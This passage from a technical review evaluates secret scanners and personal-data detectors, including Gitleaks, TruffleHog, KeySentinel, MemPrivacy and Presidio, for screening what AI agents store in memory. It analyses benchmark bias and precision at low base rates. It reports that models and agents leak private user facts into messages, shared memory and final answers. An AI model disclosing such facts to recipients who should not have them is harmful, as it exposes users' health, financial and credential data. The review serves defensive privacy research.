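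| Scanner | Secrets found | True recall | Recall on the benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 60% | 75% |
| B | 40 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 40 | 40% | 30% |

B and C find the same number of secrets, but B appears much better. C's precision also appears to be 48% (24 of 50) but is really 80%. The benchmark underrates C more as C finds more of the secrets that A and B overlook.

Basak and colleagues acknowledge that their results may favour Gitleaks and TruffleHog. The size of any advantage is unknown, because measuring it would require a search for secrets that doesn't depend on either scanner. Even with any such advantage, TruffleHog's recall was only 52%.

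### Database passwords (2024)

*AssetHarvester* (Basak, English and colleagues, 2024) finds database passwords differently, by following values through the code to the function that opens the database connection. It can therefore recognise `123456` as a password, although the string fails every test of randomness. It also uses regexes to find connection strings and looks for server addresses within three lines of a possible secret.

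The researchers tested it on 2,114 database secrets from 188 of the SecretBench repositories, where it had 92% precision and 90% recall. None of the nine scanners from the earlier comparison exceeded 49% precision or 40% recall. Gitleaks, which had the highest overall recall in that comparison, found 2% of these secrets.

A different definition of a secret probably accounts for much of that drop. SecretBench labels only 162 database and server addresses and 150 passwords as "true", far fewer than 2,114. The new test must therefore include many values that SecretBench labels as harmless or puts in another category. One of the paper's examples is the password `root` for a database on the developer's own computer, which many people would not count as a secret.

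The 90% also comes partly from familiar data, since the researchers designed the program after studying a sample from the same repositories. They also applied it to 15 other repositories and asked the developers about the results. Of the 18 developers who replied, 15 agreed with the results, which supports the program's precision but doesn't test its recall.

The program also found 86 secrets that are missing from SecretBench. This confirms that the collection has gaps, at least for database passwords in Python code.

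### Code from three platforms (2025)

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce these biases in *Hey, Your Secrets Leaked! Detecting and Characterizing Secret Leakage in the Wild* (2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) by not selecting files based on whether they matched a pattern. They sampled about 1.8 million files from GitHub, PyPI (the public registry of Python packages) and mini-programs, which are small apps that run inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat.

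They still needed scanners to find candidates, because nobody could read that many files. The paper describes running all the available scanners and lists six, but a reply to the reviewers mentions seven, presumably counting KeySentinel, the scanner the paper introduces. Together they reported 709,125 candidates. Scripts removed recurring false alarms, including 194,948 pieces of page styling, and two security experts judged the rest without knowing which scanner had reported each one. The experts accepted 11,826 as secrets, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.91. Some reviewers still questioned how reliable manual labelling on this scale could be.

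Using more scanners reduces the advantage of any one of them, but the benchmark still omits secrets that all of them missed, so measured recall is also likely to be higher than true recall.

KeySentinel extracts candidates with 910 regexes and then applies six filters. One filter splits each candidate into words and rejects it if too much of the string is meaningful. This removes long variable names that have high enough entropy to look random. Without this filter, precision would fall from 91% to 42%, while recall would stay at about 82%. Because passwords that people choose often contain words, KeySentinel uses a small neural network for them instead.

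On the whole benchmark KeySentinel had a precision of 91.18%, a recall of 81.71% and an F1 of 0.86. Gitleaks came second with an F1 of 0.37. Ggshield had a precision of 73% but found only 15% of the secrets, and TruffleHog had a precision of 2% and a recall of 11%. The gap between the first two scanners was much larger outside GitHub:

| Platform | True secrets | Gitleaks: precision, recall, F1 | KeySentinel: precision, recall, F1 |
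| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | 7,659 | 61%, 56%, 0.59 | 91%, 81%, 0.86 |
| PyPI | 3,138 | 17%, 56%, 0.26 | 92%, 82%, 0.87 |
| WeChat | 1,029 | 9%, 88%, 0.16 | 90%, 83%, 0.87 |

Gitleaks had a lower F1 outside GitHub entirely because its precision fell. Its recall was the same on PyPI as on GitHub and much higher on WeChat. It reported between 7,600 and 10,200 strings on each platform, but the WeChat files contained only about a seventh as many secrets as the GitHub files, so most of its reports there were bound to be wrong. It also raised about three times as many false alarms per file on WeChat as on GitHub.

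KeySentinel's results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers seem to have tuned it partly on the data they tested it on. They adjusted the word filter by repeatedly examining candidate secrets, and they explain the design of another filter by what they saw in the benchmark. However, they later ran KeySentinel on 80 million files and checked samples of 300 detections, and found a precision of 91% on GitHub, 92% on PyPI and 96% on WeChat. They did not similarly check recall on those files.

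They also scanned seven code repositories inside an IT company. KeySentinel reported 858 secrets, and the researchers asked the owners about 104 of the most dangerous ones. The owners confirmed that 38 (37%) were valid. A scanner can therefore be right nine times out of ten about whether something is a password or key, even when most of the ones it reports no longer work.

In another comparison, Zhou and colleagues asked two language models to list any secrets in 1,000 files, half of which contained secrets.

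| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Seconds per file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 39% | 0.41 | 7.57 |
| o1-preview | 63% | 63% | 0.63 | 19.61 |
| KeySentinel | 91% | 81% | 0.86 | 0.36 |

GPT-4 Turbo reported a variable named `services_jwt` as a secret, although the program only creates the token when it runs. O1-preview avoided that mistake but flagged `123456` as a password in a line that prints a test message. Both models are from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The benchmark also put them at a disadvantage, because it would count a real secret they found as a false alarm if the scanners had missed it. Their task was harder than the one in the study by Rahman and colleagues, because they had to find the secrets in whole files instead of judging strings that regexes had already extracted.

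### Newer tests (late 2025 and 2026)

Recent tests of Gitleaks and TruffleHog are much smaller. *Argus* (2025) reports 370 false alarms from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks on ten popular GitHub repositories. These counts alone don't give the precision, which also depends on how many real secrets each scanner found. In a separate TruffleHog scan of 2,022 repositories, 76% of all reports came from repositories with more than 50 reports each. A few unusual repositories can therefore largely determine a test's result.

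Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, examined how the characters next to a key can cause scanners to miss it, which earlier studies had not tested systematically. She generated keys from the scanners' own patterns and placed each one in 12 settings, such as in quotation marks, in a web address or as a function argument. A key is equally secret in every setting, so a scanner that finds it in one and misses it in another has a fault. Mishra tested Gitleaks 8.21.2, TruffleHog 3.82.13 and her own scanner.

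For six of the nine key types that Gitleaks covered in this test, it missed every unquoted key in a function call. For example, it found an AWS key ID in `cfg = "AKIA..."` but not in `f(AKIA...)`. This is because its published rules accept these keys only if they are followed by one of a few characters, such as a quotation mark, a space or a semicolon. Commas, closing brackets and `&` aren't included, so Gitleaks also misses these keys in the middle of a web address, where `&` separates one value from the next.

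Mishra's own scanner had a rarer fault, which made it miss some keys that end in a hyphen. Some of its patterns end in `\b`, which matches only at the edge of a word. There is no such edge between a hyphen and a quotation mark because neither is a word character, so the pattern fails when a quoted key ends in a hyphen. If the last character of a SendGrid key (for an email service) is random, this happens to one key in 64. Replacing `\b` with `(?![A-Za-z0-9_])`, which only forbids a letter, digit or underscore after the key, solved the problem. Mishra's first attempt also forbade a hyphen there, which made two rules miss keys they had previously found.

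Neighbouring characters did not affect TruffleHog's detection, but it detected only six of the ten key types when each key was alone in a file. It missed AWS key IDs on their own but reported all of them when the matching secret access key was in the same file. Across the types in this part of the test, detection rose from 67% for single keys to 83% when the matching credentials were present, and to 100% with several credentials in one file. It was 83% in a realistic settings file. A test of isolated keys therefore understates how well TruffleHog would do on most real code.

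Mishra then ran all three scanners on 400 generated keys, 40 of each type. Her own scanner found all of them, Gitleaks 80% and TruffleHog 60%. Gitleaks rose to 90% when she gave the JSON Web Tokens a proper internal structure, because it had correctly rejected the malformed ones. She declines to rank the scanners on these figures. Each scanner found either all 40 keys of a type or none, so the test amounts to ten observations per scanner, not 400. Her scanner and TruffleHog differed on four types, all of which only hers found. If the two were equally good, all four would still favor the same scanner with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%.

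Which scanner raised the fewest false alarms depended on the text. On 700 harmless lines, 200 of which Mishra had made to look like credentials, her scanner raised 17 false alarms, while Gitleaks and TruffleHog raised none. On 292,527 lines from four real projects, her scanner raised the fewest alerts, with 0.03 per thousand lines against 0.21 for Gitleaks and 0.23 for TruffleHog. However, one of the four projects was her own, and her scanner has exceptions suited to that project's files. On the other three projects, her scanner raised 10 alerts, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27. All ten of hers were false, and six of them came from copies of the same template for a database address, which had the words "username" and "password" in place of login details.

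## How accurately can personal data be found in conversations?

Pattern matching works for email addresses and card numbers but misses much of what people tell an assistant about themselves. Many API keys have a fixed prefix and length that a pattern can match. Names have no fixed format, and a word like "Will" can be a name in one sentence and a verb in the next. Address formats vary by country, and people shorten addresses. People also disclose things indirectly. For example, "I keep my insulin in the office fridge" suggests that the speaker has diabetes.

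The harm also depends on who receives the information, as with Marta's clinic appointment. Sensitivity is hard to rate even without a particular recipient in mind. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for detecting personal data, sensitivity ratings agreed in 90.5% of cases, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.25. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 87% agreement, presumably because most items had the same rating.

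### MemPrivacy's levels and dialogues

Chen and colleagues published MemPrivacy in May 2026. Its small generative models list the private parts of a message before the message reaches a remote memory system, and give each part a type and one of four levels:

| Level | What it covers | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PL1 | Preferences and habits, which the model should leave alone | Liking science fiction, running at 6 a.m., feeling under pressure |
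| PL2 | Information that can identify or trace someone | Full name, phone number, employer, IP address |
| PL3 | Information likely to cause serious harm if it leaks | Diagnosis, salary, religion, travel itinerary |
| PL4 | Credentials that work immediately, and business secrets | Password, verification code, API key, client list |

A detail's level depends on its meaning. Spending 86 yuan at a supermarket is not private under these rules, but spending 1,800 yuan on a checkup at a fertility clinic is PL3. In Marta's message, the connection string is PL4 and the clinic appointment is PL3. The levels don't match the GDPR's definition of personal data, which covers even a note that a named person runs at 6 a.m.

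To train and test the models, Chen and colleagues invented 200 users, each with about 50 types of private information, and generated conversations in which the users reveal this information directly or in passing. Half of the conversations in this dataset, MemPrivacy-Bench, are in Chinese and half in English. They trained the models on the conversations of 160 users and tested them on those of the other 40. The test set has 12,674 messages and 29,967 private items, and 81% of the messages contain at least one item. A second test set uses conversations of 20 users from PersonaMem-v2, an existing benchmark for personalised assistants. Only 22% of its 5,041 messages contain private items, a share that Chen and colleagues consider closer to real use.

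Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 drafted the labels for both test sets. Six people then checked the text, level and type of each item, and Chen and colleagues report that the checked labels were 98.08% accurate. This figure covers only labelled items, so it doesn't measure how many private details both models missed.

Training had two stages and started from Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. In the first, the model learned from correct lists, and in the second, F1 served as the reward. For each message in the second stage, the model wrote eight different lists, and a program calculated the F1 score r of each list. The program then compared each list with the others for the same message:

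r̃ = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose there were only four lists, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The first would get +1.4, the last −1.4 and the other two zero. Training makes lists with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. For the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, the first training stage raised F1 on MemPrivacy-Bench from 59.34 to 85.64, and the second added only 0.33 points.

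### What the score measures

Chen and colleagues pair each item that a model lists with an item in the correct list and average three scores:

- *Text* scores 1 for an exact match. Descriptions get partial credit for overlapping words, but a password or similar value scores 0 unless it matches exactly.
- *Level* scores 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise.
- *Type* scores the similarity between the embeddings of the two type names, so a synonym gets most of the credit.

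Suppose the correct item is "appointment at the diabetes clinic" and a model lists only "diabetes clinic", with the right level and a type name whose similarity is 0.9. Both words are correct, but the model found only two of the five, so the text score is the F1 of 100% precision and 40% recall, or 0.57. The item's score is (0.57 + 1 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.82.

If a model lists `k7Vq2x` instead of `k7Vq2xLm9T`, the text score is 0, but the item can still score 0.67 for the right level and type. A model that marks exactly the right text but gives the wrong level and an unusual type name might score less. The resulting precision and recall therefore don't measure what share of private text a screen would remove.

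| Model | MemPrivacy-Bench F1 | Seconds per message | PersonaMem-v2 F1 | Seconds per message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MemPrivacy-4B-RL | 85.97 | 2.05 | 94.48 | 0.44 |
| MemPrivacy-0.6B-RL | 84.66 | 1.63 | 93.40 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.41 | 32.87 | 86.59 | 29.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.99 | 4.62 | 88.06 | 3.23 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 35.50 | 0.34 | 85.27 | 0.24 |

The smallest MemPrivacy model did nearly as well as the largest, which suggests that learning the labelling rules mattered more than size. Gemini and GPT-5.2 received those rules only as instructions, while the MemPrivacy models were trained on thousands of examples from the same generator. But Gemini and GPT-5.2 were also used in drafting the labels, which probably favoured them.

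The high scores on PersonaMem-v2 are less impressive than they look. Chen and colleagues appear to calculate F1 for each message and average the results, since Gemini's F1 of 86.59 is lower than both its precision (86.68) and its recall (86.82). An F1 calculated directly from those two figures would fall between them. If correctly returning an empty list for a message with nothing private earns a perfect score, a model that never flagged anything would average about 78. The timings suggest that the test did include such messages. MemPrivacy-4B-RL took about a fifth as long per message as on MemPrivacy-Bench, and PersonaMem-v2 has about a fifth as many private items per message.

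On this reading, OpenAI Privacy Filter's 85.27 is only seven points above the score for flagging nothing. If it made no mistakes on the messages without private data, it averaged 32 on the messages that contained private data, compared with 74 for MemPrivacy-4B-RL.

### Why OpenAI Privacy Filter scored so low

Chen and colleagues attribute the filter's score of 35.50 on MemPrivacy-Bench partly to its eight categories and partly to Chinese text. They don't report scores by language or category, but other figures in the paper limit how much each factor could explain.

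PL3 items make up 49% of the private items in the test set. Many are diagnoses, incomes, beliefs or court records, and the filter has no category for these or for age, gender, employer or job title, which are PL2. A detector that found every PL2 and PL4 item but no PL3 items would have 51% recall, while the filter had 34%. The filter doesn't output levels, so its score depends on how Chen and colleagues translated its categories into levels. A detector with perfect spans and types but no credit for levels would score only 67.

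Chinese text accounts for at most half of the possible points. Even if the filter scored zero on every Chinese message, its overall score of 35.5 would mean about 71 on the English ones, still well below the MemPrivacy models.

Outside tests also suggest that the filter's categories matter more than language. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, tested it on two types of data it is meant to find, and it found 99% of email addresses and 95% of phone numbers in one multilingual dataset. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports an F1 of only 0.587 on 100 synthetic texts. Dates caused 44.5% of the false alarms there, and addresses outside the English-speaking world were the largest group of misses. Language therefore matters too, especially for addresses, but the missing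 categories lower recall in every language.

Training a model for a particular domain may not take much data. Hsu and Berlin cite Uppala's finding that another small model outperformed the unmodified filter after training on 100 to 1,000 labelled examples from the target domain.

### SP-Mem's results on a fixed list of types

*What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports much better detection when memories are stored. Its memory system, SP-Mem, extracts facts from a conversation and tags the private values in them before saving anything. On the dialogues of 100 synthetic users, it had a precision of 0.965 and a recall of 0.992. Precision ranged from 0.957 for medical users to 0.975 for students.

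Wang and colleagues defined 37 types of private information, such as diagnosis, bank account and home address. They made the test easier by using this list to generate the user profiles and then giving it to SP-Mem for detection. The list omits religion, political views and sexual orientation, so SP-Mem could not lose points for missing them. It also omits passwords and API keys, so SP-Mem might store Marta's connection string as an ordinary fact.

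Many of the values also had regular formats, such as 12 digits for a bank account. The other facts about the users were mostly preferences in areas such as music, food and pets, and Wang and colleagues had removed sensitive topics from these. That left few borderline cases like the insulin in the fridge.

SP-Mem's accuracy of 0.996 is not very informative on its own. The accuracy, precision and recall together imply that only about 9% of the classified items were private, so a system that tagged nothing would have been about 91% accurate.

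### Presidio and GLiNER

Tests of recall on real conversations are hard to find, because someone would have to read people's private messages and label every disclosure. Researchers usually insert invented details instead. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026), for example, uses more than 10,000 conversations between people in which the names, phone numbers and addresses are synthetic. The paper compares its method with Presidio, an open-source toolkit that combines patterns with a model for recognising names.

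Hsu and Berlin, of Cisco, came closer by measuring false alarms on real conversations. They took 100,000 chats from WildChat, a collection that users had agreed to share for research. For each type of data, they set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the chats. They then measured recall on two mostly artificial benchmarks. Two of the detectors are GLiNER models, which let users name the categories they want when they run the model.

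The results for four types of data in one benchmark, AI4Privacy, show how much recall depends on the labels. The first figure in each cell uses new labels that GPT-5 Mini produced from Cisco's definitions, and the second uses the benchmark's original labels:

| Type | Cisco's model | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | OpenAI Privacy Filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email address | 100% / 100% | 98% / 98% | 98% / 98% | 99% / 99% |
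| Phone number | 90% / 80% | 81% / 74% | 94% / 89% | 95% / 95% |
| Credit card number | 98% / 96% | 69% / 57% | 57% / 42% | not compared |
| Social Security number | 92% / 24% | 49% / 13% | not compared | not compared |

Cisco's model has a recall of 92% for Social Security numbers under the new labels and 24% under the original ones, although its output is the same. The original labels count many numbers that nothing in the text identifies. For example, they mark a passport number in the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" Hsu and Berlin had two other language models review a sample of the disagreements between the two sets of labels, and they agreed with the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases. The new labels are probably better, but they also favour Cisco's model, which was trained on labels made in the same way.

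The detectors often found a number but labeled it as the wrong type. NVIDIA's model, for instance, classified a German credit card number as a tax number. Such an error matters only if the screen treats the two types differently, for example by blocking one and storing the other.

Presidio did badly in two other benchmarks. In *REDACT*, it found only 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also found just 2% of partial mentions and 7% of disguised ones. This weakness is expected, because patterns suit complete identifiers. It matters for memory because agents paraphrase and shorten what users tell them.

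*PIIBench* (2026) merged ten public datasets and tested eight systems on them. Presidio came first with an F1 of 0.14. It has a detector for card numbers but found none of the 23 in the test. If that detector applies the Luhn check, it would reject about nine in ten made-up numbers. The overall scores are probably also low because the datasets had different rules for what to label. Both benchmarks are therefore better evidence of what Presidio misses than of how often it would fail on a particular agent's notes.

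Names are difficult for newer models too. The models in *GLiNER Guard* (2026) did best on emails, phone numbers and addresses in legal and medical texts, but a model trained specifically to find personal data was better at names and usernames.

### Facts that identify someone in combination

A detector can mark every sensitive span correctly and still leave enough text to identify someone. Suppose an agent's notes say that an unnamed user lives in a town of 100,000 adults, develops software, works on an invoicing program, cycles to work and has twins. If the facts are independent, the expected number of people who fit them all is the population multiplied by the share who fit each one:

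100,000 × 1/50 × 1/40 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 0.1

The first three facts leave about five candidates. Adding the twins reduces the expected number to 0.1, so anyone who fits all the facts is very probably the only one. No single fact would identify the user, and almost no one would consider cycling or working on an invoicing program private.

MemPrivacy partly addresses this problem by marking an employer, job title or school even when it appears alone, because someone could later combine them. This catches more identifying details but also removes many that the agent may need. The model reads only the current input, not the whole memory, so it can't detect when a harmless new fact completes an identifying description. A check on merged records could detect this, but it would need to estimate how many people share each combination. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces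 MemJoin, a benchmark for privacy risks that arise across sessions.

Making details vaguer doesn't fully solve the problem either. SP-Mem can store "healthcare professional" instead of "nurse", for example, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such general descriptions may still allow someone to identify the user.

### Whether the recipient should have the information

Contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its setting. A patient's blood pressure belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to a financial adviser. The reading is the same text in both messages, so no span detector can distinguish the appropriate disclosure from the violation.

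*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models respect this difference when they write messages from memory. It uses ten fictional users with an average of 147 stored facts each, and about 46 tasks per user, such as applying for a loan or explaining symptoms in an emergency room.

Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 judge which facts each task required and which would be wrong to share. GPT-5 answered repeatedly from the viewpoints of three types of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned about it, and the researchers kept only unanimous answers. For an average task, these covered about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold. The remaining 56 facts, or 38%, had no unanimous answer, so many of these decisions may have no single right answer for a detector to learn.

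Each model received all of a user's facts and wrote five messages for every task. A fact counted as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Required facts shared, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

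The leak rate rises with use because every message is another chance for a leak. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. Repeating each task five times brought the total to 25.1%.

Some leaks had nothing to do with the task, such as a message to an emergency room that mentioned a withheld bonus of $3,500. Others were harder to avoid because the relevant topic included both necessary and unnecessary details. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14% of those it didn't need. Stricter instructions reduced the leaks, but the models also left out more of the required facts.

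These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. GPT-5 also had an advantage because it was tested against its own labels. The count of leaks is conservative because it includes only facts whose full value appears in a message, not hints. In *CI-Work*, a separate benchmark of agents at work, Fu, Qin and colleagues found violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%.

What an agent stores also affects how much it leaks. When Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 more facts that were inappropriate for a task, it leaked more of them without sharing more of what the task required. Keeping facts out of memory would therefore prevent some leaks, but a fact that one recipient shouldn't see may be one that another needs. When the agent saves Marta's appointment, the screen can label it as health data, but it can't determine whether the next message will go to her doctor or her employer.

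## Do the published accuracy figures hold for memory writes?

Published precision figures are usually too high for secrets in agent memory, because most test sets contain a much larger share of secrets than ordinary notes do. Recall is probably lower too, since many scanners rely on features of code that notes lack. Nobody appears to have published a benchmark of how well detectors find credentials in text an agent is about to store, so the size of the drop is unknown.

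### Precision when secrets are rare

A detector's false-positive rate, F, is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision depends on this rate, on the recall R and on the base rate π:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

As an illustration, suppose that 500 of 100,000 memory writes (0.5%) contain a secret, and that a classifier has 98.5% recall and a 1.5% false-positive rate. It catches about 492 of the 500 secrets. It also flags 1.5% of the 99,500 harmless writes, which is about 1,492 false alarms. Only a quarter of the flagged writes contain a secret. The same classifier looks much better where sensitive items are more common:

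| Base rate | Where this share occurs | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | The illustration above | 25% |
| 2% | Issue reports in a field test | 57% |
| 15.5% | Regex matches in SecretBench | 92% |
| 22% | Messages with private details in PersonaMem-v2 | 95% |
| 50% | A test set with equal numbers of secrets and harmless strings | 98.5% |

Rarity is therefore mainly a problem for secrets. People mention personal details often enough that precision suffers much less.

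The 92% applies if regexes first pick out candidates and the classifier judges only those. Secrets that the regexes miss don't count against this figure, but the system still stores them. The 15.5% may not hold for notes either, since an agent that records many code changes produces many harmless matches.

The classifier that Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned on code did better than the one in the illustration, with 97.5% recall and 4 false alarms on 1,500 harmless strings. At a base rate of 0.5%, these rates would give a precision of about 65%, but with so few false alarms the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 87%. All 1,500 harmless strings had matched a regex, so ordinary notes might cause fewer false alarms. The researchers trained another version on data in which 16% of the strings were secrets, but they tested it on the same set, where half were secrets. Its F1 of 0.973 therefore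 doesn't show how precise it would be when secrets are rare.

If 0.5% of memory writes contain secrets or personal data, a detector with 98.5% recall can wrongly flag only about one harmless write in 1,800 if 90% of its flags are to be correct. Hsu and Berlin warn that detectors that do well on benchmarks can still flag too much ordinary text. They applied their limit of one wrongly flagged chat in 1,000 to each type of data separately, so a screen that uses all 12 of their types could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of chats.

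### Secrets in issue reports

Issue reports, in which people describe a fault in a program or ask for help, are the closest text to memory writes on which secret detection has been measured. Like an agent's notes, they mix prose with commands, error messages and settings. In *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs*, Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues (2024) collected reports from 27,121 public GitHub repositories by searching for words such as "key" and "token". They removed common harmless strings with 22 regexes, then extracted 54,148 candidates with the same 761 regexes that SecretBench used. They labelled every candidate by hand, without testing whether any key worked. The paper reports 5,881 secrets, but the counts for its training, validation and test sets add up to 5,851.

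The test set had 8,123 candidates, of which 888 (10.9%) were secrets. Each model received a candidate with a window of 200 characters around it.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regexes and an entropy test | 11% | 98% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with examples | 55% | 87% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o with examples | 70% | 93% | 0.80 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 92% | 93% | 0.93 |
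| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 96% | 92% | 0.94 |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned | 95% | 94% | 0.94 |

The entropy test barely improved precision, because accepting every candidate would already give 10.9%. All the recall figures count only secrets that a regex had matched.

Precision can mislead when test sets contain different shares of secrets. When given examples, GPT-4o had 93% precision on the code test, where half the items were secrets, and 70% on issue reports. The drop comes entirely from the smaller share of secrets in the issue reports. GPT-4o's false-positive rate was lower there, at 4.8% against 6.8% on the code test.

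Recall doesn't depend on the base rate in this way, so it better shows how the type of text affects detection. Llama 3.1 8B missed 2.5% of the secrets in code and 8% of those in issue reports, although both studies fine-tuned it and used windows of the same size. Some of the difference may come from labelling. In one report, the labellers marked the password in `AIRFLOW_PASSWORD=airflow` as a secret, while the model treated it as a well-known default.

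Ahmed and colleagues also ran a field test on 1,489 reports from 178 repositories, of which 30 contained secrets. The model found 26 of the 30 and raised 25 false alarms, for a recall of 87% and a precision of 51%. Because the test had only 30 secrets, the true recall could be from about 70% to 95%. The F1 of 81.6% in the paper's abstract is an average over secrets and harmless reports. The F1 for secrets alone is 64.2%.

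According to a later paper by the same group, CodeBERT produced the field result. If so, the lower base rate alone would have reduced its precision from 92% to about 67%. The rest of the drop came from a false-positive rate of 1.7%, nearly twice the rate in the original test. An operator who corrects only for the base rate could therefore still overestimate precision.

The researchers read 500 randomly chosen reports to check for secrets the regexes had missed and found none. This is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. If 2% of the reports contained secrets, as in the field test, only about ten did, so the regexes could still miss up to a quarter of all secrets.

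*IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension, built on the CodeBERT model, that checks an issue report before the user posts it, much as a write-time screen checks a note before the agent stores it. The check took 0.2 seconds on average. On issue reports, the paper reports 55% precision and 94% recall for TruffleHog, and 49% precision and 90% recall for Gitleaks. Those recall figures are probably too high, because most of the benchmark's regexes came from TruffleHog.

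### From issue reports to memory notes

People often paste commands and logs into issue reports unchanged, while a memory system may have a model reword them. A reworded note such as "The password of the billing account is k7Vq2xLm9T" lacks the file name, variable name and assignment operator that help scanners detect secrets. A regex may therefore miss the note, in which case a classifier that judges only regex matches never receives it.

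Mishra found that some Gitleaks rules miss a key when a comma follows it. Those rules would also miss a key followed by a full stop, such as one at the end of a sentence.

OpenAI's tests of Privacy Filter also suggest that secrets are harder to detect in prose than in code. De Bourcy and colleagues report that the model marked 96.5% of the tokens that belonged to secrets in code from CredData, while recall in their short artificial sentences was 36% to 71%. Prose alone may not explain the gap, because the two tests also used different secrets and counting tokens gives long keys extra weight. The code result is also weaker when scored by exact span, with an F1 of 0.62 compared with 0.84 for tokens.

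Some leaks can be found only by reading prose and code together. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, and found credential leaks in 520 (3.1%). Identifying 76.3% of the cases required reading the description alongside the code. The most common cause was debugging output, which agent software copies into the context window, and from there a credential can easily end up in a note.

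Scores for personal data vary just as much between texts. Uppala measured an F1 of 0.855 for Privacy Filter on one synthetic dataset and 0.559 on another. In OpenAI's own tests, the model's F1 was 0.96 on a general benchmark but 0.545 on a dataset of medical and legal questions. Different labelling rules caused part of this drop, because only details about the person asking count as personal data in the medical and legal dataset. After OpenAI fine-tuned the model on a tenth of that dataset's training examples, F1 rose to 0.96.

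Pattern matching loses less accuracy on unfamiliar text when the data have a fixed format. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Presidio detected every Social Security number and IP address in both familiar and unfamiliar text. On the unfamiliar text, a Qwen language model missed 22% of names and labelled nearly half of the credit card numbers as Social Security numbers.

### One find or every copy

*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), which compares scanners on live web applications, counts each distinct credential once, much like the looser recall measure in the comparison of nine scanners. This way of counting can hide serious failures in screening memory writes.

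Suppose an agent tries to write each of 100 secrets into five differently worded notes, and the screen catches 90% of these writes at random:

| What the evaluator counts | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Secrets caught at least once | Nearly 100% |
| Writes caught | 90% |
| Secrets kept out of all five notes | 59% |

If the screen instead catches every copy of 90 secrets and no copy of the other ten, all three scores are 90%. Real screens probably fall in between, since a missing pattern causes the screen to miss every copy of a secret, while a change in wording causes it to miss only some.

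A single stored copy of a private fact can be enough to cause a leak. *AgentTell* (2026) tested what web-browsing agents reveal about private facts, such as the user's occupation. Agents recorded the fact in memory in 93% of sessions when the task required it and in 25.5% when it didn't. In both cases, more than 80% of the sessions in which they recorded it led to a leak. These were personal facts, so the rate for passwords may differ.

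### Tests on agent traces and memory

Most benchmarks for agent memory don't test how well memory writes are screened. *HEAMS* (2026), a collection of such benchmarks, describes tests of whether agents reveal stored facts in the wrong setting, whether they forget information on request and whether malicious text gets into memory. screenpipe's *ScreenLeak* compares twelve systems on screen text, screenshots and records of agents using computers, but it targets personal data. *PRISM* (2026) covers secrets that agents leak while generating text.

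*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) is the closest test of detectors. It uses 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task came with 29 sensitive fields, of which the agents needed only three. Five models from 2024 produced 4,979 usable runs. When several agents worked together, unneeded fields reached their shared memory in 46.7% of runs and the final answer in 27.2%.

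To find leaks, the researchers combined a search for planted markers, patterns for formats such as card numbers, and a small language model that judged whether text revealed a field in other words. They tested these methods on 1,000 pieces of agent traces:

| Method | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted markers only | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Markers and patterns | 99% | 18% | 0.2% |
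| Language model only | 94% | 93% | 6.2% |
| All three | 95% | 93% | 4.8% |

The first method, which the paper calls "regex only", searches for markers that the researchers had inserted, so we can learn little about secret scanners from its 8% recall. The low recall of patterns is more informative because it shows how often agents reworded what they passed on.

These figures are consistent only if about half of the test pieces contained a leak. If only 0.5% did, the full method's precision would be about 9%. The last column also shows fewer false alarms when methods are added. That can't happen if the system flags whatever any of them flags, so either it combines them differently or one of the rates is wrong. Most of the fields were personal or business data, such as diagnoses and salaries, so the result doesn't measure recall for credentials.

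### Measuring a screen in use

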